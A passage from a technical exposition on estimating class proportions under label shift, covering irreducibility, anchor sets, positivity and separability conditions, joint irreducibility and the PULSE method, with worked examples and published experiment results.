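Blanchard and colleagues also defend irreducibility as the only natural choice in their problem with wrong labels, where each of two samples contains some of the other class. They require a rule for recovering the two pure classes to have four properties. It must work for any two different samples, treat the classes alike, change its estimated shares only slightly when the true shares change slightly, and keep recovering the same classes when the mixing is slight. The only rule with all four properties chooses the solution in which each class is irreducible with respect to the other. This is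 a good argument for using irreducibility when nothing is known about the classes, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for any particular disease. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that a rule limited to normal distributions, for example, could consistently give a different answer.

An anchor set gives a rate of convergence, which irreducibility does not, but this rate is less useful than it looks. Scott's theorem applies to each pair of distributions separately. Its constant grows as the anchor set shrinks, and the analyst does not know the set's size. The lower bound of 1/6 on the worst average error applies to anchor sets too, because an anchor set can be too small to show up in the sample. An anchor set therefore gives a usable guarantee only if the analyst can also specify its minimum size.

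Conversely, estimates can converge quickly without an anchor set. In the example where the known disease had the wider spread, let p be the fraction of the known class left in the tails. G/H falls roughly as p³, while the standard error grows as 1/√(np). Balancing the two gives an error that shrinks roughly as n^(−3/7), close to the n^(−1/2) rate with an anchor set. Estimates converge far more slowly in the example with equal-variance normal markers, although both examples satisfy irreducibility and neither has an anchor set.

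Exact irreducibility also depends on inputs that are too rare to study. For the marker with means 0 and 0.5 and a true share of 0.4, the maximal proportion rises from 0.40 to 0.46 if g/h stops falling at a marker level of 5. Only about three in a million patients with the known disease have higher levels, so a sample of 100,000 of them would probably include none.

An analyst can more usefully defend the claim that some region contains a reasonable part of the known class and very little of anything else. Suppose doctors can argue that 10% of patients with the known disease have marker levels in a range that is at most a hundredth as common among everyone else. If the true share is 0.4, overlap in that region can raise the estimate by at most 0.006. As with the antibody found in 10% of patients, about 13,000 examples of each kind would reduce the standard error to 0.02, whether or not G is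 exactly irreducible.

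## Conditions for several known classes

A hospital usually has labelled examples of many diseases, which overlap with one another and with any new disease. Treating each known class as a separate one-class problem makes the one-class assumptions harder to satisfy, because an anchor set for pneumonia must exclude influenza as well as any new disease. But the labelled data show how the known classes overlap, and using this information can recover the correct class proportions where separate estimates are wrong.

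### Weak positivity, strong positivity and separability

Garg and colleagues' 2022 paper on open set label shift gives three conditions for data with finitely many possible inputs. The conditions apply to a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each known class, where each entry is the probability that the class produces the input. Each condition requires a set of rows whose inputs the novel class never produces, but they differ in what they require of the known classes in those rows.

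Weak positivity requires the columns to be linearly independent within those rows (full column rank), so that no column is a weighted sum of the others. An analyst who knew which rows these were could calculate the known classes' shares from the test frequencies there, because only one set of shares would fit.

Strong positivity requires the rows to form a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal. Each row then belongs to a single known class, so every known class has its own anchor set, free of the novel class and all other known classes.

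Separability requires the rows to include every input any known class can produce, and the columns must again be linearly independent. The novel class then never overlaps a known class, but the known classes may overlap one another.

With one known class, the matrix has a single column, which is linearly independent if any entry is non-zero. Weak and strong positivity then both mean that an anchor set exists, and separability becomes the no-overlap assumption.

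"Separability" also has other meanings. Ramaswamy and colleagues use it for their condition on functions. In topic modelling, according to *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017), it means that every topic has a word that no other topic uses, which is closer to strong positivity.

### Recovering the shares

Suppose a test has four possible results, and the true shares are 0.5 for disease A, 0.3 for disease B and 0.2 for a new disease. Strong positivity holds in this example:

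| Result | Disease A | Disease B | New disease | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The proof that strong positivity is sufficient applies the one-class argument to each known class. For class j, the ratio f/hⱼ is at least πⱼ everywhere and equals πⱼ in the row that belongs to class j alone, so its minimum is the class's share. The shares are 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 for disease A and 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 for disease B, which leaves 0.2 for the new disease.

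In the next example the shares are the same, but separability holds instead:

| Result | Disease A | Disease B | New disease | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Neither known disease has a result of its own, so strong positivity fails. Estimating each disease separately gives 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 for A and 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 for B, which leaves no room for the new disease. But results 1 to 3 come only from known diseases, so the analyst can ignore result 4 and solve an ordinary label shift problem:

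0.6π_A + 0.2π_B = 0.36
0.3π_A + 0.3π_B = 0.24
0.1π_A + 0.5π_B = 0.20

Any two of these equations give 0.5 and 0.3. In general, the known shares are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv, where A is the matrix restricted to the known classes' inputs and v is the vector of test frequencies of those inputs. Linear independence guarantees that the inverse exists.

The third equation could have been inconsistent with the other two, so unlimited data can refute separability, but they cannot confirm it, because halving both known shares and assigning the rest to the new disease fits the same test frequencies. The solution of 0.5 and 0.3 is therefore unique only among solutions that satisfy separability. The same is true of strong positivity.

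### In what sense weak positivity is necessary

Garg and colleagues prove that weak positivity is necessary for identifying the shares when every class is present in the test data. This result needs some interpretation, since the shares are never unique among all possible explanations, and a slightly different proof makes it clearer.

Suppose weak positivity fails, and take all the rows that the novel class never produces. The columns are linearly dependent there, so some numbers v₁ to vₖ, not all zero, satisfy

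v₁h₁(x) + … + vₖhₖ(x) = 0

in each of these rows. Now change every known share from πⱼ to πⱼ + εvⱼ. The known classes still account for all of the test data in these rows. In the other rows the novel class absorbs the difference, and if ε is small enough its probabilities there stay positive.

The new explanation has different shares, but the novel class can produce exactly the same inputs as before. An assumption that only restricts which inputs the novel class can produce therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Weak positivity is necessary for all assumptions of this kind, but not for assumptions about the form of the distributions, such as the density ratio model.

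The proof also requires a finite number of possible inputs, because with infinitely many, the novel class's positive probabilities could get arbitrarily close to zero. Normally distributed classes violate all three conditions, but some of their proportions can still be identified from the tails.

When inputs are continuous, changing the densities at a few points can make dependent columns independent without changing the distributions. Garg and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter definition of independence, which requires the integral of |v₁h₁(x) + … + vₖhₖ(x)| over the region to be positive unless every v is zero.

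### When several explanations satisfy weak positivity

Weak positivity is not sufficient with two or more known classes. Garg and colleagues show this with an example with two known classes and five possible inputs, presented here as results for 10,000 patients. The last three columns give the number of patients with the new disease under different shares of A, B and the new disease.

| Result | Disease A | Disease B | Test patients | New, if 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | New, if 0.19, 0.5, 0.31 | New, if 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 |
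|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 3,560 | 680 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2,070 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 900 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 420 | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3,050 | 3,050 | 3,050 | 3,050 |

In the first explanation, the new disease never produces results 3 and 4. The known shares must then satisfy 0.2π_A + 0.1π_B = 0.09 and 0.1π_A + 0.04π_B = 0.042, and the only solution is 0.3 and 0.3. In the second explanation, results 1 and 2 are free of the new disease and give 0.19 and 0.5. Both explanations satisfy weak positivity and fit the test data exactly. (In the second, the new disease produces result 3 with probability 20/3,100 = 0.00645. The paper prints 0.0645, which would make the probabilities add up to 1.058.)

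The paper gives only these two explanations, but the third one in the table, where the new disease never produces results 2 and 3, also satisfies weak positivity. Disease B's share could therefore be 30%, 48% or 50%. Choosing between these requires knowledge from outside the test data. For example, a doctor might know that the new disease cannot produce results 3 and 4.

In other cases, weak positivity is enough. Garg and colleagues give a second example with four possible results:

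| Result | Disease A | Disease B | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Six pairs of results could be free of the new disease. Results 1 and 2 give shares of 0.4 and 0.2, which leave 0.4 for the new disease. Every other pair gives an impossible answer, such as a share of 1.87 for disease A from results 3 and 4. The shares are therefore unique among explanations that satisfy weak positivity, although the example satisfies neither strong positivity nor separability.

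The same check works for any finite set of inputs. With k known classes, the analyst takes each set of k inputs with linearly independent columns, solves for the k known shares, and rejects the solution if any share is not positive or if it leaves any input with a negative number of patients. If exactly one solution remains, weak positivity identifies the shares. Garg and colleagues note that this takes exponential time. With 100 inputs and ten known classes, there are about 17 trillion sets to try.

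### A joint limit on the novel share

Even with no assumption about the novel class, the known classes together cannot produce more of any input than the test data contain. The largest total share they can have is therefore the solution to a linear programming problem, which means maximising a sum subject to linear inequalities. With two known classes, the analyst maximises π_A + π_B subject to

π_A h_A(x) + π_B h_B(x) ≤ f(x) for every input x,

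with neither share negative.

In the five-result example, result 2 sets the upper limit on the known diseases' total share. Both known diseases produce it with probability 0.3, and 20.7% of test patients have it, so 0.3(π_A + π_B) ≤ 0.207. The total share is therefore at most 0.69, and the new disease's share is at least 0.31. Known-disease shares of 0.19 and 0.5 satisfy all the inequalities and reach this limit, so no tighter limit is possible without an assumption.

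Here, the separate upper limits on the shares are 0.42 for disease A, because of result 4, and 0.636 for disease B, because of result 1. They add up to more than 1, so they do not show that a new disease exists. In the four-result example, the separate limits of 0.48 and 0.5 imply a novel share of at least 0.02, while the joint limit implies at least 0.4.

Blanchard and Scott (2014) define the joint limit for arbitrary distributions as the maximum collective proportion in *Decontamination of Mutually Contaminated Models*. It equals the maximal proportion of a single artificial class that mixes the known classes in the ratio giving the highest value. Their estimator converges to this limit and, with high probability, does not fall below it, so subtracting the estimate from 1 gives a valid lower limit on the novel share from a finite sample. Katz-Samuels and colleagues knew of no estimator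 of this quantity with a proven rate of convergence.

The largest total may not determine the individual shares. In the five-result example, disease B can have any share from 0.48 to 0.5 while the total stays at 0.69. Blanchard and Scott give a simpler case in which the test data are spread evenly over the values 0, 1 and 2. One known class is spread evenly over 0 and 1, and the other over 1 and 2. The largest total is two thirds, and any split of it between the two classes is possible.

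Under strong positivity, the joint limit equals the true total, because no class can exceed its share in its own row. The same holds under separability, where the known classes account for all of the test data on every input they can produce. Weak positivity does not guarantee this. If the true shares in the five-result example are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the known classes' true total is 0.6, so the limit of 0.69 is too high.

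### Joint irreducibility

Blanchard and Scott also extend irreducibility to several classes. They call a set of distributions jointly irreducible if no mixture of some of them contains a share of any mixture of the rest. Equivalently, a weighted sum of the distributions can be a valid distribution only if no weight is negative. With two classes, this is the "mutual irreducibility" that Blanchard and colleagues assume in their work on wrong labels.

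If the known and novel classes are jointly irreducible, the second definition quickly gives the shares. Suppose the true shares are π₁ to πₖ with total s, and another explanation has shares ν₁ to νₖ with a total below 1. What remains for its novel class is proportional to

(π₁ − ν₁)h₁(x) + … + (πₖ − νₖ)hₖ(x) + (1 − s)q(x).

Once rescaled, this must be a valid distribution, so none of the weights can be negative and every νⱼ is at most πⱼ. The true proportions are therefore the largest possible shares for all the known classes at once, so separate estimates and the joint limit give the same answer.

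*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) assumes that, for each class, no mixture of the other classes contains a share of it. This condition is equivalent to joint irreducibility, although it looks weaker. If a weighted sum of the class distributions with several negative weights is a valid distribution, adding back all but one of the negative terms and rescaling gives another valid distribution with a single negative weight. A mixture of the other classes then contains a share of the class with that weight, which violates the condition.

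With finitely many inputs, joint irreducibility means that every class has an input that no other class produces. Strong positivity requires this only of the known classes. The known classes' shares can be estimated without requiring it of the novel class. In the strong positivity example above, the new disease has no result of its own, but the estimates were correct.

With continuous inputs, joint irreducibility can hold even if every class can produce every input, so it covers cases that strong positivity does not. It doesn't cover every case of separability, because it also restricts the known classes. In the separability example, disease A's distribution is a mixture in which disease B's distribution has weight 0.2, so joint irreducibility fails even though the class proportions are identifiable. An analyst can check the restriction on the known classes using labelled data alone.

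Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested whether real classes have regions of their own, which is sufficient for joint irreducibility. They estimated the region occupied by each class and counted how many examples of every other class fell inside it. In breast tumour data, 18% of one class and 38% of the other fell inside the opposite class's region. For three species of iris, the figures were 0%, 17% and 19%. They consider the assumption reasonable because these figures are far below 100%. However, each estimated region contained only 84% to 89% of its own class's examples in both data sets, so the true overlap could be larger. The test also requires labels for every class, so a hospital could not apply it to a new disease.

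### Normal classes and the convex hull

Blanchard and Scott, as well as Katz-Samuels and colleagues, give normal distributions with a common variance as an example of classes that are jointly irreducible even though they have the same support. Two such classes are always jointly irreducible if their means differ. With three or more, joint irreducibility depends on where the means are.

If normal classes have equal covariance Σ, the ratio of class i's density to class j's is

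hᵢ(x)/hⱼ(x) = exp[(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant].

To estimate class j's share separately, the analyst needs a direction in which this ratio falls towards zero for every other class at once. Such a direction exists only if μⱼ lies outside the convex hull (the smallest convex region) of all the other means, including the novel class's mean. With a single feature, only the classes with the lowest and highest means meet this condition, but with two features any number of classes can, for example if their means lie on a circle.

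Suppose a blood marker has mean 0 in disease A, 2 in disease B and 4 in a new disease, with variance 1 in each, and all three shares are 1/3. Disease A's mean is outside the range of the others, and f/h_A falls to 1/3 at very low marker levels. For disease B,

f(x)/h_B(x) = ⅓[1 + exp(2 − 2x) + exp(2x − 6)].

Disease A becomes more common relative to B at lower levels, and the new disease does at higher levels. The ratio is lowest at x = 2, where it equals ⅓(1 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.424. The separate estimates are 0.333 for A and 0.424 for B, which leaves 0.243 for the new disease instead of 0.333.

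Removing disease A first gives the right answer. Subtracting ⅓h_A from f leaves ⅓(h_B + h_new), and dividing this by h_B gives ⅓[1 + exp(2x − 6)], which approaches 1/3 at low marker levels. Of the remaining classes, disease B is now at the low end of the marker range, so its share can be read from the lower tail.

The estimates depend on which known disease is removed first. If the analyst removes disease B first, with its estimated share of 0.424, nothing is left at x = 2. Disease A can produce that level, so its estimated share is then zero, and the new disease gets 0.576. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that removing the known classes one at a time, in any order, recovers the remaining class, but their proof assumes joint irreducibility, which fails here.

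For normal classes with equal covariance and different means, a correct order always exists. While any known class remains, the remaining means have at least two extreme points, so at least one belongs to a known class, which the analyst can remove next. But the correct order depends on the novel class's mean, which is unknown. If the new disease had mean −2 instead of 4, the analyst would have to remove disease B first.

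The same example shows why the direction of irreducibility matters. Liu and colleagues state the condition for several classes the other way round, requiring that no class be a mixture of the other classes and some further distribution. The three normal classes satisfy this, because each becomes negligible compared with any mixture of the others somewhere in the tails. But the condition does not determine their shares. Lowering disease A's share by 0.0061 and raising B's by 0.0122 leaves

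0.3333h_new + 0.0061h_A − 0.0122h_B,

which is never negative, so shares of about 0.327, 0.346 and 0.327 also fit the test data. At the largest change for which the remainder stays non-negative, which these figures round, the remainder reaches zero at one marker level, and this second explanation satisfies Liu and colleagues' condition too. It also reaches the joint limit, so without any assumption the new disease must have a share of at least 0.327, slightly below its true share of 0.333.

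## Estimating several proportions separately or together

An analyst with ten known diseases can run a one-class estimator ten times or estimate the ten shares together. Sanderson and Scott do the first. They treat each known class in turn as the positive class and everything else in the test data, including the other known classes, as its G. The maximal proportion of class j in the test data is the estimate of its share, and the novel class gets what remains:

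novel share = 1 − (π̂₁ + … + π̂ₖ).

Under their version of joint irreducibility, each maximal proportion equals a true share. All the estimates from Blanchard and colleagues' 2010 estimator then converge to the true shares, including the share of the novel class. This was the first consistent method for a problem in which one class has no labelled examples, but it has no convergence rate because the 2010 estimator has none.

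In practice, the method trains a separate classifier for each known class. It fits a smooth curve to the ROC curve to reduce noise at the right-hand end, then estimates the class's proportion from that end. The consistency proof does not cover this shortcut.

### The 2014 experiments

Sanderson and Scott tested the method on 13 two-class data sets and five with three to seven classes. They varied one class's share from 1% to 99% and added up the absolute errors over all classes.

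They first gave every method labelled examples of every class. Allowing for a novel class when none was present made the estimates worse. On the five larger data sets, the total error averaged 0.143, compared with 0.097 for counting the labels that a classifier assigned. Fitting all the ROC curves together, with the shares forced to add up to one, reduced the error to 0.114. That constraint can't be used when a novel class may make up an unknown share of the total.

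Sanderson and Scott then withheld the labels of one class. As that class's share grew, the competing methods' errors rose linearly, while Sanderson and Scott's method adapted. The competing methods could hardly have done better, because Sanderson and Scott set those methods' estimates of the withheld class's share to zero. The estimated shares of the known classes still added up to one, so the total error was at least twice the withheld class's true share.

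The same paper gives approximate 95% confidence limits. These contained the true share in 95% of cases on the two-class data sets and 97% on the others, but only 82% on the smallest data set, which had 109 training and 33 test examples. The lower limit for a class is one minus the sum of the other classes' upper limits. If one class has no labelled examples, it has no upper limit, so a lower limit can be calculated only for that class.

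### How small errors add up

Small overestimates of the known classes' shares can add up to a large underestimate of the new class's share. Suppose ten known diseases each have a share of 0.07 and a new disease has 0.30. If the analyst overestimates every known share by 0.02, the known total rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and the new disease's estimated share falls to 0.10, a third of its true value.

Overlap can only raise the estimates, so its errors add up across classes. Suppose class j has a true proportion of 0.07 and, in the region where it stands out most, the density of everything else is a fiftieth of class j's. The estimate is then too high by (1 − 0.07) × 0.02, or about 0.019. Ten such errors lower the novel class's estimated proportion by about 0.19. Ten independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, would partly cancel and typically change the total by only about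 0.06.

With more classes, even smaller errors per class can reduce the estimated novel share to zero. Garg and colleagues estimated the proportions separately on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with 85 known classes and a true novel share of 0.298. An average overestimate of 0.0035 per known class would have been enough. The actual errors in the known shares added up to 6.31. Since the true known shares total only 0.70, the estimated ones must have added up to at least 5.6, or 560% of the test data. The error in the novel share was 0.298, equal to the true share, so its estimate was evidently zero.

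The classifiers from the same experiment made the opposite error and labelled too many examples as novel. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier for each known class and called an example novel if all 85 rejected it. This rule correctly labelled 99% of the novel examples but only 23% of the known ones. The proportion estimates therefore implied that the novel class was absent, even though the classifiers labelled most of the test data as novel.

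### PULSE step by step

PULSE, Garg and colleagues' alternative, replaces the k separate problems with one. If the analyst knew the relative shares of the known classes, πⱼ/s, where s is their total share, she could mix the labelled examples in those proportions. The mixture would have density

h′(x) = (π₁/s)h₁(x) + … + (πₖ/s)hₖ(x),

and the test data would be f(x) = s h′(x) + (1 − s)q(x). This is an ordinary PU problem with a single positive class, and its only unknown share is s. The method has five steps:

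1. Split the labelled and test data into training and held-out parts, and train an ordinary classifier on the labelled training examples to tell the k known classes apart.
2. For each known class, apply Best Bin Estimation to the classifier's score for that class, using held-out examples. Divide the k estimates by their sum to get relative shares.
3. Resample the labelled examples in these proportions.
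4. Train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell the resampled examples from the novel class, and estimate s.
5. Multiply s by the relative shares to get the known shares, and combine the two classifiers.

Step 4 uses (TED)ⁿ, the 2021 procedure that alternates between estimating the share and discarding the test examples that look most like known ones. Early estimates of s are often close to 1, which would discard nearly every test example, so the discriminator first trains without discarding any. Garg and colleagues decide how long this initial training lasts using an estimate of the classification error that needs no labels for the novel class.

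To illustrate step 5, suppose the discriminator gives an 80% probability that a patient has a known disease, and the first classifier assigns equal probability to pneumonia and influenza. If the two were equally common in the labelled data but pneumonia is three times as common as influenza among the test patients, the 80% splits into 60% for pneumonia and 20% for influenza. The remaining 20% is the probability of the new disease.

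According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), methods like PULSE are rare, and most others give each input an uncertainty score and label the input novel if its score exceeds a threshold. The best threshold depends on how common the novel class is. PULSE first estimates the novel class's share, then uses it to decide how many test examples to treat as novel during training.

PULSE also needs little compute when there are many classes. It trains two networks regardless of the number of known classes, and the repeated part of step 2 only sorts and counts scores. Separate estimation needs k classifiers, although they can share most of one network.

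### What renormalising removes and what it leaves

Dividing the k estimates by their sum removes any error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor. For example, if every estimate is 20% too high, the relative shares are still correct. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate also cancels if the true shares are equal, as with the ten diseases at 0.07.

Part of the error remains when the shares are unequal. Suppose one common disease has a share of 0.25, nine rarer ones have 0.05 each, and a new disease has 0.30. Each known share is again overestimated by 0.02.

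| | Common disease | Each rarer disease | New disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| Separate estimate | 0.270 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| True relative share | 0.357 | 0.071 | – |
| Renormalised estimate | 0.300 | 0.078 | – |
| Final PULSE estimate | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.357 |

Renormalising makes the rarer diseases look too common relative to the common one. The last row assumes unlimited data, strong positivity and a discriminator that finds every region belonging to a single disease. In such a region for class j, the ratio of the test data to the resampled data is the true share divided by the estimated relative share. This is 0.25/0.300 = 0.83 for the common disease and 0.05/0.078 = 0.64 for each of the others. Best Bin Estimation uses the lowest ratio, so it estimates the known total as 0.64 instead of 0.70.

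Under these conditions, errors in the relative shares always lower the estimated total for the known classes. The average of the k ratios, weighted by the estimated relative shares, is exactly s, so the smallest ratio can't exceed s. PULSE therefore overstates the novel class here by 0.057, whereas separate estimation understated it by 0.20.

Overlap with the novel class still raises the known total, but now only once. If the novel class is a fiftieth as common as the resampled known classes in the discriminator's best region, the known total rises by 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. In the earlier example, the same degree of overlap raised the total by 0.19 under separate estimation, because the other nine known diseases also contaminated each of the ten estimates.

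Renormalising does not help when the errors fall mainly on one class. The first classifier trains only on known classes, so it does not learn to give novel examples low scores. If the new disease resembles pneumonia, many patients who have it may score highly for pneumonia, and the estimate of pneumonia's relative share will then be too high.

PULSE also doesn't make full use of the labelled data on overlap between known classes. In the separability example from the previous section, the true shares were 0.5 and 0.3 for the known diseases and 0.2 for the new one, while separate estimates gave 0.6, 0.4 and zero. PULSE would use 0.6 and 0.4 as the relative shares of the known diseases. The lowest ratio of the test data to that mixture is 0.20/0.26 = 0.77, so the new disease's estimated share would be 0.23. This is much better than zero, but solving the equations for both known diseases at once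 gives exactly 0.2.

Garg and colleagues call the renormalising step a heuristic and hope to replace it with a direct joint estimate. In early experiments, they found methods based on strong positivity more stable and more accurate than those based on separability.

### An error bound that grows with the number of classes

Garg and colleagues bound the total error in the known shares from step 2. Let Aⱼ be the top bin with the lowest ratio for class j, Gⱼ the distribution of everything else in the test data, n the total number of labelled examples and m the number of test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the k absolute errors is at most

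Σⱼ (1 − πⱼ)Gⱼ(Aⱼ)/Hⱼ(Aⱼ) + C[√(k³ ln(4k/δ)/n) + √(k² ln(4k/δ)/m)],

where C is a constant that depends on the sizes of the bins. The samples must also be large enough for the smallest bin.

The first term is the overlap error from the one-class theorem, summed over the classes. It is zero if every known class has a pure top bin. The rest is sampling error. If the labelled examples are spread evenly, each class has n/k of them, so its sampling error is proportional to √(k/n) + √(1/m), apart from the logarithm. Adding these errors over the k classes gives the powers of k in the formula. Going from 10 known classes to 100 while keeping this part of the bound the same would take about 1,000 times as many labelled examples and 100 times as many test examples.

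The proof concerns the shares before renormalising, so it also applies to an analyst who uses the same classifier and subtracts the sum of the shares from one. It therefore does not explain why PULSE does better.

A second theorem bounds the error in the novel share. The bound has one term for the mismatch between the resampled examples and the real mix of known classes, one for the impurity of the discriminator's top bin, and terms for sampling error. The sampling terms no longer grow with the number of classes k, which affects the bound only through the mismatch. In the example with one common disease, the mismatch accounts for the whole error of 0.057.

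Like the one-class theorem, both leave open whether training will produce pure bins. On CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues checked the first classifier's bins against the true labels and found that small bins were nearly pure for every known class, while larger bins were less pure. They note that the whole method can fail if it doesn't find a pure bin.

### The 2022 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven data sets: the two CIFAR collections, Entity30 (photographs of objects and animals), Newsgroups-20 (forum posts), Tabula Muris (mouse cells), BreakHis (breast tumour images) and DermNet (photographs of skin diseases). For each, they chose some classes at random, merged them into a single novel class and gave the known classes random shares.

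They compared it with separate estimation using the same one-class methods, and with a plain domain discriminator. The discriminator is a single classifier trained to tell all the labelled data from the test data, combined with Elkan and Noto's estimator. This approach assumes that the known classes keep their relative shares. BODA is one of five methods from open set domain adaptation, a field that adapts classifiers to new data without specifying exactly how the data may change. The table shows the absolute error in the novel share, averaged over three runs.

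| Data set | Known classes | True novel share | PULSE | Separate | Domain discriminator | BODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.215 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.331 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 0.298 | 0.078 | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.410 |
| Entity30 | 24 | 0.394 | 0.054 | 0.394 | 0.135 | 0.189 |
| Newsgroups-20 | 16 | 0.373 | 0.061 | 0.373 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Tabula Muris | 28 | 0.637 | 0.058 | 0.307 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
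| BreakHis | 6 | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.077 |
| DermNet | 18 | 0.313 | 0.043 | 0.313 | 0.083 | 0.207 |

Estimating each proportion separately worked reasonably well with six or nine known classes but failed badly with 16 or more, and on four data sets the error equaled the entire share of test data from unseen classes.

On CIFAR-100, the domain discriminator had a smaller error than PULSE, 0.046 against 0.078, although Garg and colleagues write that PULSE beat the alternatives on every data set. The discriminator's error was still slightly smaller, 0.041 against 0.052, when both methods started from a network that had already learned image features without labels. But when the novel class made up 0.45 and 0.57 of the test data, the discriminator's error rose to 0.092 and 0.187, while PULSE's was 0.052 and 0.088. The discriminator's good result at a novel share of 0.298 may therefore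 be partly due to errors that happened to cancel.

PULSE also did poorly on Newsgroups-20 when the novel share was 0.77. Its error was 0.179, compared with 0.064 for the domain discriminator.

It did classify the test examples most accurately on all seven data sets in the main comparison. On CIFAR-100 it labelled 63% correctly, against 36% for separate estimation and 47% for the best domain adaptation method. Separate estimation was more accurate on CIFAR-10 when the novel share was larger, labelling 90% correctly against 84% at a share of 0.58.

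The estimates of the known classes' shares were much less accurate than those of the novel share. On CIFAR-100, PULSE's errors for the 85 known classes added up to 0.365, while their true shares added up to 0.70. On DermNet, the errors added up to 0.41 and the true shares to 0.69, which is an average error of 0.023 for diseases with an average share of 0.038. A hospital could have learned roughly how many patients had a new disease, but not how many had each known disease. On CIFAR-10 and Tabula Muris, separate estimation was more accurate than PULSE for the known shares but less accurate for the novel share.

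PULSE's accuracy also depends heavily on the one-class methods inside it. When Garg and colleagues replaced both Best Bin Estimation with DEDPUL and the discarding step with another PU loss, the error in the estimated share of the novel class rose from 0.008 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.078 to 0.231 on CIFAR-100.

This comparison put the domain adaptation methods at a disadvantage. They are not designed to estimate shares, so Garg and colleagues counted the examples each method labelled as novel, and they ran the methods with default settings. Choosing the best threshold for one method, DANCE, and removing one of its training terms raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 76%, still well below PULSE's 86%.

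All the shifts were simulated. The labelled and test examples came from the same collections, so class-conditional invariance held by construction. Most of the novel classes were quite distinct from the known ones. They were less distinct in a test on photographs of faces, where the known classes were age groups up to 70 and the novel class was everyone older. In that test, PULSE's error in the novel share was 0.01, compared with 0.11 for separate estimation and 0.08 for the domain discriminator.

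### Comparisons since 2025

PULSE does less well in more recent comparisons, though these use different data or measures. Liu and colleagues found its estimates biased on a phone price dataset that suits their own density ratio model.

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* tests how well methods rank novel examples above known ones, using SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. In the version where the known classes do not change, PULSE's area under the ROC curve was 0.82 and a domain discriminator's was 1.00. The discriminator's assumption that the known classes keep their shares holds in this version, and so does PULSE's assumption of class-conditional invariance. The result concerns ranking, so it does not show which method would better estimate the share of novel examples.

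The novel class made up only about 7% of the test data in that benchmark, compared with at least 21% in the 2022 experiments. Small shares may be hard for PULSE's discarding step. If the true known share is 0.93 and the estimate is 0.97, the program keeps only 3% of the test examples as novel, so it discards more than half of the novel class even if it ranks every example perfectly. Small shares are also realistic, since a disease that appeared a month ago is more likely to make up 7% of patients than 30%.

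Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, estimate the shares without training a new discriminator for each test set. They use one classifier for the known classes and another that separates known from novel inputs, and their estimation has three stages, which include expectation-maximisation. They then correct the known-class classifier for the new shares without retraining it. The second classifier is trained to recognise novel inputs using reference examples from outside the known classes, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how that classifier behaves on the real novel class. PULSE learns the difference from the test data themselves, so it needs a new discriminator whenever the test data change.

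## Correcting estimates with outside knowledge when irreducibility fails

When irreducibility fails, estimators of the maximal proportion converge to a share that is too high. An analyst can still recover the true share with information from outside the two samples, such as the probability that the most typical patients have the known disease.

### Three applications without certain cases

Zhu and colleagues describe three applications where they expect irreducibility to fail. One is the search for nuclear material with a gamma-ray detector, which records the energies of incoming particles. Some particles come from a source of interest, such as caesium-137, and the rest from background radiation. Inspectors can measure the source's spectrum in a laboratory, but the background varies from place to place, so they have no labelled sample of it. The background usually covers all of the source's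 energies and others besides. Part of the background is therefore indistinguishable from caesium, and an estimator of the maximal proportion counts it as caesium.

A wider range does not in general imply that irreducibility fails, although Zhu and colleagues infer this from the range alone. Normal distributions with equal variances are a counterexample. But a detector sorts energies into a finite number of bins, and irreducibility does fail if background particles reach every bin that the source reaches.

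In marketing, a company has data on past buyers and wants to know what share of a new group of customers will buy. Age, income and similar features never make a purchase certain. If even the customers most likely to buy do so only a quarter of the time, the estimate converges to four times the true share, or 20% when the true share is 5%.

The last application is health surveys on conditions that people under-report, such as smoking and intimate partner violence. The known class is the people who report the condition. Suppose 20% of a population smokes and 80% of smokers say so, regardless of their other features. The known class then makes up 16% of the population. If some people's features identify them with certainty as smokers, the estimate of this share converges to 0.16/0.8 = 20%, because even those people have only an 80% chance of reporting that they smoke.

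In this example, the "overestimate" of 20% is exactly the share of people who smoke. Zhu and colleagues first describe their target as the prevalence of the condition, but their formulas define it as the share of people who report having it. A health service planning treatment for smokers would be better off with the uncorrected figure. If some smokers are more willing to report than others, the uncorrected figure falls below the share who smoke.

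### Knowing one probability, or a limit on it

Let p(x) be the probability that a test example with input x belongs to the known class. Bayes' rule gives p(x) = κ∗h(x)/f(x), so

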